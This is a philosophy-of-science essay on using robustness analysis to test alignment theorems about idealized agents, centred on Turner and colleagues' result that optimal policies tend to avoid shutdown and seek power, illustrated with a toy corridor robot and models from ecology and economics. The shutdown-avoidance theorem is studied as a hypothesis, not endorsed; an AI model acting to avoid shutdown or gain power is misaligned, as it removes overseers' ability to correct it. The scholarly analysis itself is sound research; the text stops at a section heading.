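# Robustness Analysis of Idealized Models as a Test for Alignment Theory

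## Idealized models in alignment theory

Alignment theory is the part of AI safety research that uses mathematics to study whether artificial agents will act as their designers intend. Many of its theorems concern idealized agents, which always pick the best available action, compute without limit or update their beliefs perfectly. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves one of the best known: in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions (roughly, most goals one could give it) make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The paper also notes that in complicated environments even superhuman systems rarely act optimally, which raises the question of whether the theorem applies to systems that someone might actually build. Robustness analysis, a method from the philosophy of science, addresses such questions by rederiving a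 result under different assumptions to find out which assumptions the result depends on.

Here, a model is a simplified stand-in for some part of the world, which philosophers call its target. An idealization is a deliberate distortion in a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives frictionless planes, point masses, and "omniscient and fully rational agents" as standard examples. Alignment theorists favour the last of these but did not invent it. Leaving out a property is milder than distorting it. An astronomer who tracks only the positions of the planets makes no false claim about their other properties, but one who treats them as perfect spheres does.

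A theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this conclusion follows", so it remains true even when the assumptions are false. For example, a theorem about frictionless planes is true even though no such planes exist. But the proof does not show whether the conclusion also holds when the assumptions fail, as they do in nearly every case of interest to alignment theory.

### The basic tools

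A robot is in a corridor. If it goes left, it reaches a switch that turns it off for good. If it goes right, it reaches a junction, and from there it can roll to dock A or dock B and stay.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the formal version of this picture. It consists of a set of states (corridor, off, junction, dock A, dock B), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the action taken. The word "Markov" means that how the robot got to its current state makes no difference to what happens next. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state, and the value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect:

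$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}[R(s_t)]$$

Here $R(s_t)$ is the reward of the state at time $t$, and the discount rate $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, only the long-run average reward matters, which for this robot is the reward of the place where it comes to rest.

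This model is enough to illustrate the shutdown theorem. There are six ways to assign the rewards 0, 1 and 2 to the three resting places (off, dock A and dock B). The robot should go left in the two where "off" gets the 2, and right in the other four. Swapping the rewards of "off" and dock A turns any reward function that makes going left optimal into one that makes going right optimal. Left therefore can't be optimal in more arrangements than right, and the extra dock makes right optimal in the majority. The general proof by Turner and colleagues relies on the same kind of swap and doesn't assume that the agent wants to survive.

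In this theorem, "most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted once. Turner and colleagues concede that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, because designers try to choose good reward functions rather than assigning rewards at random.

Two more tools apply when the robot is uncertain. Suppose one dock has a charger and is worth 2, the other is empty and worth 0, and being off is worth 1. The robot does not know which dock has the charger and gives each an even chance. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so going to either dock has an expected utility of $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 1$. Being off is also worth 1, so the robot is indifferent between going to a dock and being off.

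Now a light comes on that points to the charger 80 percent of the time, and it points to A. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

$$P(\text{charger at A} \mid \text{light}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

Dock A now has an expected utility of 1.6 and the robot should go right. An ideal Bayesian agent performs this calculation without error for every hypothesis and every piece of evidence. (Strictly speaking, hidden chargers take the robot out of the setting of the shutdown theorem, which concerns agents that can see the full state of their environment.)

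### Three justifications for distortion

Philosophers disagree about what justifies a modeller in making false assumptions. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg 2007) sorts idealizations by the modeller's purpose into Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models kinds. *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg 2014) argues that each kind has its own justification. Whether an objection to an assumption is good therefore depends on why the modeller made it.

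Galilean idealization is the practice of simplifying a problem to make it solvable, intending to correct the simplification later. The name and much of the theory come from the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who wrote about Galileo's methods in 1985. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall without air resistance. He had no vacuum, so he reduced the resistance as much as he could and assumed the ideal case was close to what he observed.

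Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, a set of course notes on McMullin, includes a worked case that shows what a good correction looks like. A body of unit mass falls from rest through a medium with resistance $\mu$. Its speed is

$$v(t) = \frac{g}{\mu}\left(1 - e^{-\mu t}\right) = gt - \frac{g\mu t^2}{2} + \dots$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. In a vacuum $\mu$ is zero and the speed is simply $gt$. The expansion shows how large an error the vacuum formula makes, and also when to stop using it. With any resistance at all, the true speed levels off at $g/\mu$, while $gt$ grows for ever. A small $\mu$ is no protection if the fall is long enough.

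McMullin's own example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which applied Newtonian mechanics to an electron that moves fast enough for relativity to matter. Luo and Chua's *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) recounts how Arnold Sommerfeld then added relativity to the model. His version refined Bohr's energy levels, predicted fine structure in the hydrogen spectrum that Bohr's had missed, and reduced to Bohr's model for slow electrons. This procedure rests on a principle that Luo and Chua take from John Earman: an effect that disappears when one removes the idealizations was never genuine.

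*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* defends its idealizations in this Galilean way in its discussion section. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs. They expect the main conclusions to generalize, partly because reinforcement learning (training by reward) aims to bring learned policies closer to optimal, and they invite later work on suboptimal policies and partly hidden environments. It is reasonable to leave that work for later, but until someone does it, the defence amounts to a guess about how correcting the idealizations will affect the results.

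Removing a model's idealizations may also be difficult. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, doubt that scientists can simply reverse an idealization, since they seldom began with the full situation and removed details from it. Alignment theory seems to fit their description, because nobody started with a complete account of a trained neural network and simplified it until an optimal policy was left. Luo and Chua reply that requiring a complete account is too strong a demand. Sommerfeld's model of the atom still treated the proton as having no internal structure, but it was a useful check on Bohr's. Luo and Chua think it is enough to compare a model with a somewhat less idealized one and learn from this where the original is reliable.

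Minimalist idealization aims instead to explain a phenomenon by keeping only the factors that make a difference to it and distorting or dropping the rest. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) describes the stock example, a model of Boyle's law in which gas molecules never collide. Real molecules do collide, but at low pressure the collisions do not change the predictions, and leaving them out shows that they are irrelevant. There is no reason to expect progress to remove this kind of idealization, because putting the collisions back would only obscure the explanation.

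*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) provides an example from alignment. A decision procedure is retargetable, roughly, if changing some parameter, such as the reward function, redirects it to other outcomes. Turner wrote on his website, TurnTrout, that this paper isolates "the key mechanism" behind the earlier theorem. If he is right, optimality was not the factor that mattered. The corridor robot offers a small piece of support for this. If it is built to always head for the resting place with the *lowest* reward, it still goes right in four of the six arrangements.

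In multiple-models idealization, a modeller builds several incompatible models and does not expect a single best one to emerge. The usual reason is that the goals of modelling compete. More precise models, for example, tend to be less general. Weisberg's example is the US National Weather Service, which forecasts with three mutually inconsistent models because this improves its predictions. Turner and Tadepalli similarly model AI decision-making as optimal, as random, and as learned from an environment, though no agent could fit all three descriptions at once. Their work fits Weisberg's category only loosely, because they use the models to support one conclusion, whereas he had in mind models that serve different goals. Walmsley (2018) disputes the category itself in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, objecting that it misdescribes ensemble modelling, in which scientists run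 a group of models side by side.

Rohwer and Rice think that Weisberg's list is one short. Their case is the Hawk-Dove game, a model of why animals of the same species so often fight with restraint. Hawks escalate until they win or get hurt, and Doves back down. Winning is worth $V$ and injury costs $C$, with $C$ larger than $V$. Two Hawks get $\tfrac12(V - C)$ each on average, two Doves get $\tfrac12 V$ each, and a Hawk that meets a Dove takes all of $V$. If a fraction $x$ of the population are Hawks, the two strategies do equally well when

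$$x \cdot \tfrac12(V - C) + (1 - x)V = (1 - x) \cdot \tfrac12 V$$

which gives $x = V/C$. Natural selection on individuals can therefore keep some restraint in a population, with no appeal to the good of the species.

The population in this model is infinite, reproduces asexually and pairs off at random. Rohwer and Rice argue that biologists have no plan to correct these assumptions and do not claim to have captured the causes at work in any real species. Biologists use the model to ask whether individual selection *could* produce restraint. Rohwer and Rice call this hypothetical pattern idealization.

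Much of alignment theory looks more natural in this light. Some critics had suggested that worries about power-seeking machines come from imagining machines as people, and Turner and colleagues present their theorem partly as a reply. One idealized agent is enough to show that an agent with no human-like drives could have reason to avoid shutdown, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the optimality assumption is realistic. But the example establishes only that possibility.

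### The same assumption under different defences

Sorting alignment papers under these headings takes interpretation, because the same assumption can be defended in several ways. A theorist can defend the assumption that policies are optimal as a simplification that later work will correct (Galilean), as an irrelevant detail that makes the proof easy (minimalist), as part of one of several useful models, or as a way to show what is possible. Each defence is open to a different objection. The Galilean defence fails if the conclusion weakens as policies become slightly worse than optimal. The minimalist defence fails if something the model omits, such as the training process, determines which policies an agent ends up with. Pointing out that real systems are not optimal undermines neither defence, because both sides already accept that.

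Theorists also change their minds about which defence to use. Turner was the lead author of the 2019 paper, which expressed the hope that its results would carry over from optimal policies to learned ones. He still accepts the conclusion about power-seeking but has given up one of the reasons for believing it. On TurnTrout he now describes the focus on optimal policies as "misleading as an alignment frame", and he prefers the retargetability result because it has a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes.

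### Fragile results and idle mathematics

A theorem about an idealized agent may be of little use because it fails once someone relaxes an assumption, or because its mathematics adds nothing to the argument it accompanies.

The corridor robot can illustrate fragility. With even odds on the charger, going right and switching off are both worth exactly 1, so the robot is indifferent between them. If the odds shift to 51 to 49, the better dock is worth 1.02 and the robot should go right every time. A theorem that this robot does not resist shutdown would therefore rest on a knife-edge condition, meaning one that holds only at an exact value. Such cases are treacherous because the robot's behaviour changes completely while its expected utility barely moves, here by 0.02. This violates a requirement, due to Ronald Laymon and described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that as a real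 system comes closer to the ideal one, its behaviour must come closer too.

The result about the six reward arrangements is much sturdier. Suppose that in the corridor the robot ignores its policy a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time and flips a coin. Averaged over the six arrangements, its probability of going right is

$$(1 - \varepsilon) \cdot \tfrac23 + \varepsilon \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac23 - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{6}$$

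The tendency weakens gradually and disappears only when the robot does nothing but flip coins. (This covers one kind of error in one tiny environment. A robot whose mistakes leaned to the left would need its own calculation.)

The other fault is decorative formalism, which is mathematics that one could remove from a paper without weakening its argument. For example, a paper might define a utility function $U$ over outcomes, assume that $U(\text{on}) > U(\text{off})$, and prove that an agent that maximizes $U$ will choose to stay on. The proof is valid, but it only restates in symbols that an agent that prefers to stay on will do so if it can.

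A result can have either fault without the other. The indifference result is fragile, but its arithmetic is useful because it shows that only even odds produce the result. The theorem about $U$ holds under nearly any change to the environment, the number of states or the agent's beliefs, so it would do well on a robustness test that checked only whether it survived such changes. Its fault can be found by removing the mathematics and checking whether the remaining argument is any weaker.

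## The case for trusting results that survive changed assumptions

Sommerfeld could correct Bohr's model of the atom because he could use the theory of relativity to calculate how large its error was. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, explains that population biologists usually have no such theory. They work with several idealized models of the same phenomenon and need another way to decide which predictions to trust. Alignment theorists face much the same problem, since they have no established theory for calculating how far a trained neural network is from an optimal policy.

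### Truth and independent lies

The ecologist Richard Levins proposed a way round the problem in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He began by describing the model a perfectionist would build. It would follow the genes, ages and physiology of several species at once, and might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations. Some of its parameters would each take a lifetime to measure. Solving the equations would exceed the capacity of even good computers, and any solution would be too complicated to mean anything to a human reader.

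Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins argued that no model can maximize generality, realism and precision together. Many fishery biologists gave up generality, measuring one population carefully and making exact predictions about it. Physicists who moved into ecology tended to give up realism. They wrote general equations with exact solutions and hoped their errors would cancel out or stay small. Levins preferred to give up precision. His models often specified only whether one quantity rises or falls with another, so they could predict the direction of an effect but not its size. By this classification, a theorem about optimal policies in every finite MDP belongs with the physicists' work.

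Levins thought that only some improvements to a model require a trade-off. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) pictured the possible models as points on or inside a boundary. A poor model lies well inside the boundary and can improve in every respect at once, while a model on the boundary can improve in one respect only by getting worse in another.

Even a loose, qualitative model contains some artificial assumptions, and any of them might be responsible for its results. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If they all lead to similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," where the lies are the simplifications.

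One of his examples was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they come to tolerate a wide range of conditions. He derived it from one model with two distinct habitats and another with a continuous range of environments. Both models ignored genetics, so he added a third with one gene in two variants, and the claim held there too.

In another of Levins's examples, two quite different models agreed only because they shared a flaw. The standard equation for a population growing towards a limit $K$ seems to imply that species with a high growth rate $r$ have smaller populations on average. The biologist Egbert Leigh had derived the same result from a model of many predators and prey that had no such limit. In both models, a high $r$ also makes an overgrown population crash faster, and Levins traced the result to this unintended side effect. He noted that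 extra predation can reverse the result. If predators remove a fraction $p$ of the population per unit of time, it settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which increases with $r$. With $K = 100$ and $p = 0.2$, doubling $r$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the population from 60 to 80.

In 1993 Levins set out the reasoning in symbols. Let $C$ be the core that all the models share, $V_1, V_2, \dots$ the parts that vary, and $R$ the result. If $C$ together with each of the $V_i$ implies $R$, then

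$$C \wedge (V_1 \vee V_2 \vee \dots) \Rightarrow R$$

If the list of $V_i$ covers every admissible alternative, one of them must hold, so $C$ alone implies $R$. The list is rarely complete, but Levins claimed that confidence in the link from $C$ to $R$ should grow as the list covers a wider range. He described the aim as finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing" while still understanding the system.

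In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt generalized the idea, treating agreement between models as one form of triangulation, the practice of reaching a result by several independent routes. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) builds on his account and gives the example of Avogadro's constant, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Scientists measured it by many methods with different weaknesses and got the same answer, which would have been a remarkable coincidence if molecules did not exist.

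Wimsatt's argument also explains why several short derivations may be safer than one long one. A chain of five steps, each 90 percent reliable, holds only 59 percent of the time. But if three independent derivations each have a 30 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is less than 3 percent. Wimsatt warned that researchers can easily assume derivations are independent when they aren't, in which case the robustness is illusory.

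### The Volterra principle

Philosophers usually illustrate the method with a rule about poison. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently analysed a simple model of predators and prey. With $N$ for the number of prey and $P$ for the number of predators, it is

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN - aNP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baNP - mP$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ the death rate of the predators, $a$ the rate at which predators catch prey, and $b$ the rate at which they turn caught prey into new predators. Setting both equations to zero gives the balance point:

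$$N = \frac{m}{ab}, \qquad P = \frac{r}{a}$$

The populations cycle around this point, which is also their average over time. If $r = 1$, $m = 0.5$, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, the averages are 10 prey and 10 predators.

Suppose someone spreads a poison that adds 0.2 to the death rate of both species. The prey's growth rate falls to 0.8 and the predators' death rate rises to 0.7. The new balance is $0.7/0.05 = 14$ prey and $0.8/0.1 = 8$ predators, so the prey become more numerous even though the poison kills some of them. This effect is called the Volterra principle. A farmer who sprays a pest can end up with more of it if the spray also kills its predators.

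The model is crude. For one thing, its prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators. The remedy is to replace $rN$ with $rN(1 - N/K)$, where $K$ is the largest number of prey that the land can support. With $K = 100$ the balance before the poison is 10 prey and 9 predators, and afterwards it is 14 prey and 6.88 predators. The sizes change but the direction survives. (This follows Weisberg in treating the poison as a cut in $r$. Subtracting the extra deaths as a separate term, $0.2N$, gives 6.6 predators instead.)

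Other features of the original model do not survive. Its populations cycle forever, and the size of the swings depends only on the starting populations. If $K$ is finite, however large, the swings die away and the populations settle down. The endless cycles therefore require an infinite $K$, while the effect of the poison does not.

### Weisberg's four steps

Weisberg turns this kind of exercise into a procedure. A theorist first examines a group of models to see whether they share a result, which Weisberg calls the robust property. The group should be diverse, or the agreement may only reflect how the theorist picked the models. Weisberg next adds a limit on how many prey one predator can catch, since real predators get full. If that limit is 5 per unit of time, the three models compare as follows.

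| Model | Prey before and after | Predators before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 14 | 10, 8 |
| Limit on prey numbers | 10, 14 | 9, 6.88 |
| Limit on prey numbers, and predators that get full | 11.2, 16.4 | 9.9, 7.8 |

The second step is to find the structure that produces the result in each model. Here some algebra is enough. Suppose each predator catches $g(N)$ prey per unit of time, where $g$ can be any function that rises with $N$. Predator numbers hold steady when $b\,g(N) = m$, and prey numbers hold steady when $rN(1 - N/K) = g(N)P$. Together these give

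$$\frac{P}{N} = \frac{rb}{m}\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

The poison raises $m$, so $g(N)$ has to rise to match it, and $N$ rises too. It also lowers $r$. Each of these changes makes the right-hand side smaller, so predators become scarcer relative to prey. The exact form of $g$ has dropped out, which means that the catching rule affects how far the balance shifts but not which way. (The algebra applies to populations at rest. Predators that fill up quickly can set off new cycles, and the averages then need separate treatment.)

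Few cases are this tidy, because models may represent the same cause in different mathematical languages, and theorists then have to judge whether two structures are similar enough to count as one. In the predator-prey case, Weisberg takes the common structure from the ecologist Joan Roughgarden and joins it to the result in a robust theorem. Other things equal, if the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey, then a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators.

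So far this is mathematics. In the third step the theorist interprets it, deciding what in the world $N$, $P$ and the rest stand for. Weisberg thinks that ecologists may read the theorem as a claim about causes because they already have good evidence that such equations can represent populations. He calls this evidence low-level confirmation, and he is careful to say that it comes from past use of the equations and not from the agreement among models. (His critics doubt that such agreement is evidence of anything.)

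The last step is stability analysis, a search for the conditions that break the link between structure and result. Suppose the predators in the original model are territorial and kill each other in fights, which adds a term $-0.2P^2$ to their equation. The poison then shifts the balance from 50 prey and 10 predators to 46 prey and 8 predators. It still lowers the number of predators per prey animal, but it now reduces the prey as well. This doesn't refute the robust theorem, whose condition no longer holds once fighting replaces the background death rate as the main control on prey numbers. But it shows that "the poison favours prey over predators" is a safer claim than "the poison increases the prey". Weisberg hopes that enough work of this kind will replace the vague phrase "other things equal" with a list of the conditions that defeat a theorem.

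In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) distinguish three types of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it holds when the model's parameter values change, such as when predators catch prey at twice the rate. It has structural robustness if it holds when the theorist adds or removes a cause, such as the limit on prey numbers. It has representational robustness if it holds in a different kind of model. To test for representational robustness, Weisberg and Reisman built two models that represent individual animals instead of whole populations. They conclude that the Volterra principle is robust in all three ways.

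A change of representation is the most demanding test, because the old and new models have less in common. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023), a survey of the debate, remarks that successes of this type are hard to find. It also repeats the complaint that modellers replaced a version of the animal simulations that failed to show the Volterra principle with a more sophisticated one that did. If modellers adjust a model until it gives the expected answer, its agreement with the older models is much weaker evidence.

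### Replacing one false assumption with another

Economists constantly swap one idealized model for another. A critic might object that all these models are false, so swapping them brings nobody closer to the truth. Kuorikoski and colleagues set out to explain why the practice is sensible, and their answer depends on sorting a model's assumptions by function.

Substantive (or "substantial") assumptions state the cause that the model is about. The modeller hopes that they are roughly true and that the cause is strong. Galilean assumptions set aside some other factor that is known or presumed to matter, as when Galileo ignored air resistance. McMullin uses "Galilean" more broadly, to cover many kinds of simplification. Modellers make tractability assumptions only because they could not derive a result without them. It is often unclear what a more realistic version would be, so modellers tend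 to replace a tractability assumption with one that is equally false in a different way.

Their main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. Firms want to be near customers, and workers want to be near firms. Industry is also pushed to spread out, because some customers cannot move and firms that crowd together compete harder. In the model, industry concentrates when large-scale production is much cheaper than small-scale production, firms have strong market power and transport is cheap. The assumption that goods cost something to transport is substantive. But Krugman also had to choose a mathematical form for that cost. He used what economists call the iceberg, in which part of every shipment melts away on the journey, so that he didn't have to model a transport industry.

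Krugman's model assumes that part of every shipment melts in transit like an iceberg, which nobody believes. In 2002 Gianmarco Ottaviano and colleagues replaced this assumption with linear transport costs, and also replaced Krugman's formula for what consumers want. The new assumptions were no more realistic, but the main results stayed the same. If the concentration of industry had depended on melting goods, it should have disappeared when they were removed. Its survival makes it more likely that the result depends on the existence of transport costs, which are real.

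Bayesian updating shows how much such a test can teach. Imagine an economist who thinks it equally likely that the result comes from the core of the model and that it is an artefact of the iceberg. If it comes from the core, it will survive the switch to linear costs. If it is an artefact, suppose it has a 20 percent chance of surviving by luck. Once it survives, the probability that it comes from the core is

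$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.83$$

If linear costs distorted the model in nearly the same way as the iceberg assumption, an artefact might have a 90 percent chance of surviving, and the same calculation would give only 0.53. The test is informative to the extent that the two false assumptions distort the model in different ways.

Kuorikoski and colleagues count a replacement assumption as independent, roughly, when the modeller has no reason to expect it to cause the same error as the assumption it replaces. The models as wholes are not independent, because two models of one economy share most of their assumptions. Krugman's formula for consumers, for example, fixes how strongly demand responds to price, whereas in the replacement the response varies with the price. Both assumptions are false, but they distort the model in different ways.

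Galilean assumptions need different treatment, because removing one puts a real cause back into the model. Krugman's model assumed that transporting farm produce was free. When later economists added a cost for it, they found that industry could stay spread out even where manufactured goods were cheap to ship. Kuorikoski and colleagues don't count this against the original theorem. The mechanism still works when the added cost is absent or small, and economists have learned that the cost of transporting food affects where factories locate.

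A failed test can therefore mean either that the result was an artefact of the mathematics or that the modeller has found a cause the model left out. Kuorikoski and colleagues admit that theorists have to use judgement here, and that an assumption may change category as a field learns more.

In *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) also limit their own case, saying that robustness should not make anyone believe a theorem when none of its assumptions has empirical support. A single test is not enough either. A well-known model of how forests change assumes that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, and its author showed that the results did not depend on this. But he left other false assumptions untested, so the three did not think the results were credible yet. Confidence should build up as many researchers modify a model over the years, some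 of them hoping to show that its results fail. They don't have to call this work robustness analysis, so the argument can apply to alignment theory, where few people use the term.

### Questions to ask of an alignment theorem

For a theorem about idealized agents, the method suggests these questions:

- Which assumptions state the cause that the theorem is about, and which only make the proof possible?
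- Has anyone reached the same conclusion after replacing the assumptions that only help the proof, and do the replacements err in different ways?
- As an assumption becomes slightly false, does the conclusion weaken gradually or fail at once?
- How common is the core in real systems, and what could override it there?

The last question combines two that Weisberg asks before applying any robust theorem. He would prefer to determine by observation how common the core is.

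The proof that the corridor robot goes right in most reward arrangements assumes that it acts optimally. That looks like a tractability assumption, because the robot still tends to go right when it occasionally decides by coin flip and when it seeks the lowest reward, which are quite different departures from optimality. The core assumptions seem to be that two of the three resting places lie to the right and that each arrangement of rewards counts once.

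The result depends on counting each arrangement once, though this may look like a mathematical convenience. If designers gave "off" the highest reward 60 percent of the time, an optimal robot would go left 60 percent of the time. Applying the result to a real system therefore requires evidence about which goals designers and training actually produce, and further varying the robot's decision rule cannot supply it. Houkes and Vaesen make the general point in *Robust!* with a family of models that all assume a frictionless plane. Agreement among those models, however close, does not show that the plane is frictionless.

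## The case against counting agreement among models as evidence

Levins's argument for trusting agreement is conclusive only when the list of models is complete, which it almost never is. Orzack and Sober (1993) made this objection in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, and Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, quotes their verdict that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition". The philosopher James Woodward later turned the objection into a trade-off, which Houkes and Vaesen summarize. Agreement among a few models doesn't guarantee the result, because the true model may be missing, while agreement among all possible models would guarantee it but is unlikely to occur.

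### Proofs and observations

Suppose an ecologist who has derived the Volterra principle from three models now derives it from a fourth, without collecting any new field data. The support that the existing field evidence $E$ gives to the result $R$ depends on how probable $E$ would be if $R$ were true, and a new proof does not change that probability. Lehtinen (2015), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, credits Orzack and Sober with the argument that robustness adds no new evidence, and accepts it for direct evidence of $R$.

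Kuorikoski and colleagues, including Lehtinen, also accept that models without data cannot confirm anything empirically. They defend the weaker claim that robustness makes the inference from assumptions to conclusion more reliable. They argue that scientists have to decide which results are worth testing, and that it would be foolish to spend as much effort on a result that depends on cats being remotely controlled Martian robots as on one that follows from credible assumptions. Anyone who makes that choice is already judging models by something other than their fit with data.

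In 2025 Orzack and Sober, with Brian McLoone, raised a deeper problem. A theorem is a logical truth, and an ideal Bayesian agent gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start, so proving a theorem cannot change any of the agent's beliefs. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026), replies that the objection is about an idealized reasoner who, unlike real modellers, already knows every consequence of every assumption. Before Volterra's proof, his contemporaries probably had little confidence that the way predators and prey limit each other explained why predators had become more common in the Adriatic during the war. The proof gave them a reason to be more confident. Lehtinen admits that this reply needs a non-standard theory of probability, which McLoone, Orzack and Sober had invited others to supply.

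### What three agreeing models are worth

Imagine a theorist who starts, like the economist testing the iceberg assumption, at even odds that her result comes from the core of her model or is an artefact of some false assumption. She then derives it again from three new models with different false assumptions. If the core produces the result, all three were bound to agree. If it is an artefact, suppose it had a probability of 0.3 of reappearing in each new model, independently of the others. Her probability that the core produces the result is now

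$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3^3} \approx 0.97$$

If the artefact had a 0.9 probability of reappearing each time, the answer would be only 0.58. The theorist has to judge for herself how likely each model was to expose an artefact.

These figures measure belief about what the core implies, not about whether a real system has the core. If she thinks a particular system has a 10 percent chance of having it, the probability that the core will produce the result there is at most about 9.7 percent, and further derivations could never raise it above 10 percent.

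In 2010 Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni proposed a condition for independence: learning that the result follows from the core and one false assumption should not change anyone's expectation that it follows from the core and another. Margherita Harris objected in 2021 that it does change the expectation, because both derivations use the core. The example supports her objection. Before any test, the theorist gives the first new model a 0.65 probability of agreeing. Once it has agreed, she gives the second a probability of 0.84. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* calls Harris's criticism cogent but maintains that small gains in confidence do not depend on the condition. The calculation requires only that an artefact which has reappeared in one new model is no more likely to reappear in the next, which is a weaker condition.

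Even this weaker condition can easily fail. Suppose that, if the result is an artefact, there is a 20 percent chance that it comes from a flaw that all the models share. If each model has an independent 0.3 chance of agreeing in the remaining cases, the probability of three agreements from an artefact is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3^3 \approx 0.22$, and the theorist should be 82 percent confident in the result instead of 97. A hundred agreeing models would raise her confidence only to 83 percent, because a shared flaw would affect all of them.

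Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) argue in *Buyer beware* that models in economics and biology are seldom independent in the way robustness analysis needs. Modellers take their replacement assumptions from a standard toolbox, and they may choose the ones that preserve the result. Suppose each of three modellers privately tries five replacements and publishes one that preserves the result. An artefact with a 0.3 chance of surviving each attempt has a $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$ chance of surviving at least one, and three such publications justify only 63 percent confidence in the result.

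Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that modellers also have an incentive to show that a rival's results are fragile. They don't know whether the published record favours agreement, but they think it probably doesn't. Whether they are right depends on whether a field has enough rivals who check each other's results.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has a related worry about economics. She thinks the models' common framework "overconstrains" their results. If so, the framework is a shared flaw that swapping assumptions within it will not reveal. Kuorikoski and colleagues partly agree. They write that no amount of robustness analysis will bring a field closer to the causes at work if it never questions its core assumptions. They suggest using a wider range of frameworks, such as simulations of individual agents, but warn that a different framework may have just as many idealizations. In the example,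 reducing the chance of a shared flaw from 20 percent to 5 percent raises the ceiling on the theorist's confidence from 83 percent to 95 percent.

Chiara Lisciandra pointed out in 2017 that modellers often cannot replace one tractability assumption and hold the rest fixed, because the assumptions have to fit together for the mathematics to work. Ottaviano and colleagues, for example, changed Krugman's transport costs and his formula for consumers at the same time. If industry had stopped concentrating in the new model, nobody could have told from that comparison alone which change was responsible.

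Agreement between two models can also be ambiguous. Lehtinen's 2015 paper considers the possibility that a different false assumption produces the result in each model, so that the agreement is a coincidence. The remedy is a third model that uses neither assumption, but this only works if modellers can combine assumptions freely, and Lisciandra argues that they often can't.

### Models that could have disagreed

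Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) offers a way to decide which new models are worth building. On his account, agreement supports a hypothesis when it rules out a rival explanation of the results so far. The switch to linear transport costs did this by ruling out the explanation that industry concentrated in the earlier models because goods were assumed to melt in transit. The modeller can then look for another rival explanation to test.

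Schupbach uses a measure of how well a hypothesis $h$ explains an outcome $e$, which he devised with Jan Sprenger:

$$\mathcal{E}(e, h) = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h \mid \text{not } e)}{P(h \mid e) + P(h \mid \text{not } e)}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. In an ideal test, it is close to 1 both for the favoured hypothesis as an explanation of agreement and for the rival as an explanation of disagreement. For the first new model in the theorist's example, the hypothesis that the result is an artefact scores about 0.36 as an explanation of disagreement if the artefact would reappear with probability 0.9, 0.63 if the probability is 0.3, and 0.96 if it is 0.02. A single model with a probability of 0.02 would raise her confidence to 98 percent, slightly more than three models with a probability of 0.3 would.

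Lehtinen's 2026 paper objects that Schupbach's conditions are too strict because they require the modeller to be nearly certain, given the favoured hypothesis, that the next model will agree. Lehtinen thinks that nobody could be so certain unless they already expected the replaced assumption to make no difference, in which case the test is trivial. This objection seems hasty, because the theorist in the example is certain that the models will agree *if* the core produces the result, but has real doubts about whether it does. Complete certainty also matters little. If a result that comes from the core had only a 0.8 chance of surviving each change, and an artefact had a 0.3 chance, three agreements would still raise her confidence that the core produces the result to 95 percent.

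Lehtinen proposes two rules in place of Schupbach's conditions. When a modeller derives a result from a new combination of assumptions, confidence that each of them is needed should rise. When a modeller derives the result without a particular assumption, confidence that it is needed should fall, usually to zero. The second rule prevents someone from adding an irrelevant assumption, such as "the moon is made of green cheese", to a valid derivation and claiming support for it, because the derivation also works without it.

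The rules apply only if the modeller had some doubt about an assumption that the new derivation removes. Changing how often the corridor robot flips a coin from 10 percent to 11 is almost uninformative, since nobody thought the exact rate mattered. The finding that a robot which seeks the *lowest* reward still goes right in most arrangements is more informative, because one might well have thought that seeking high rewards was what sent the robot right.

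### Assumptions that nobody changes

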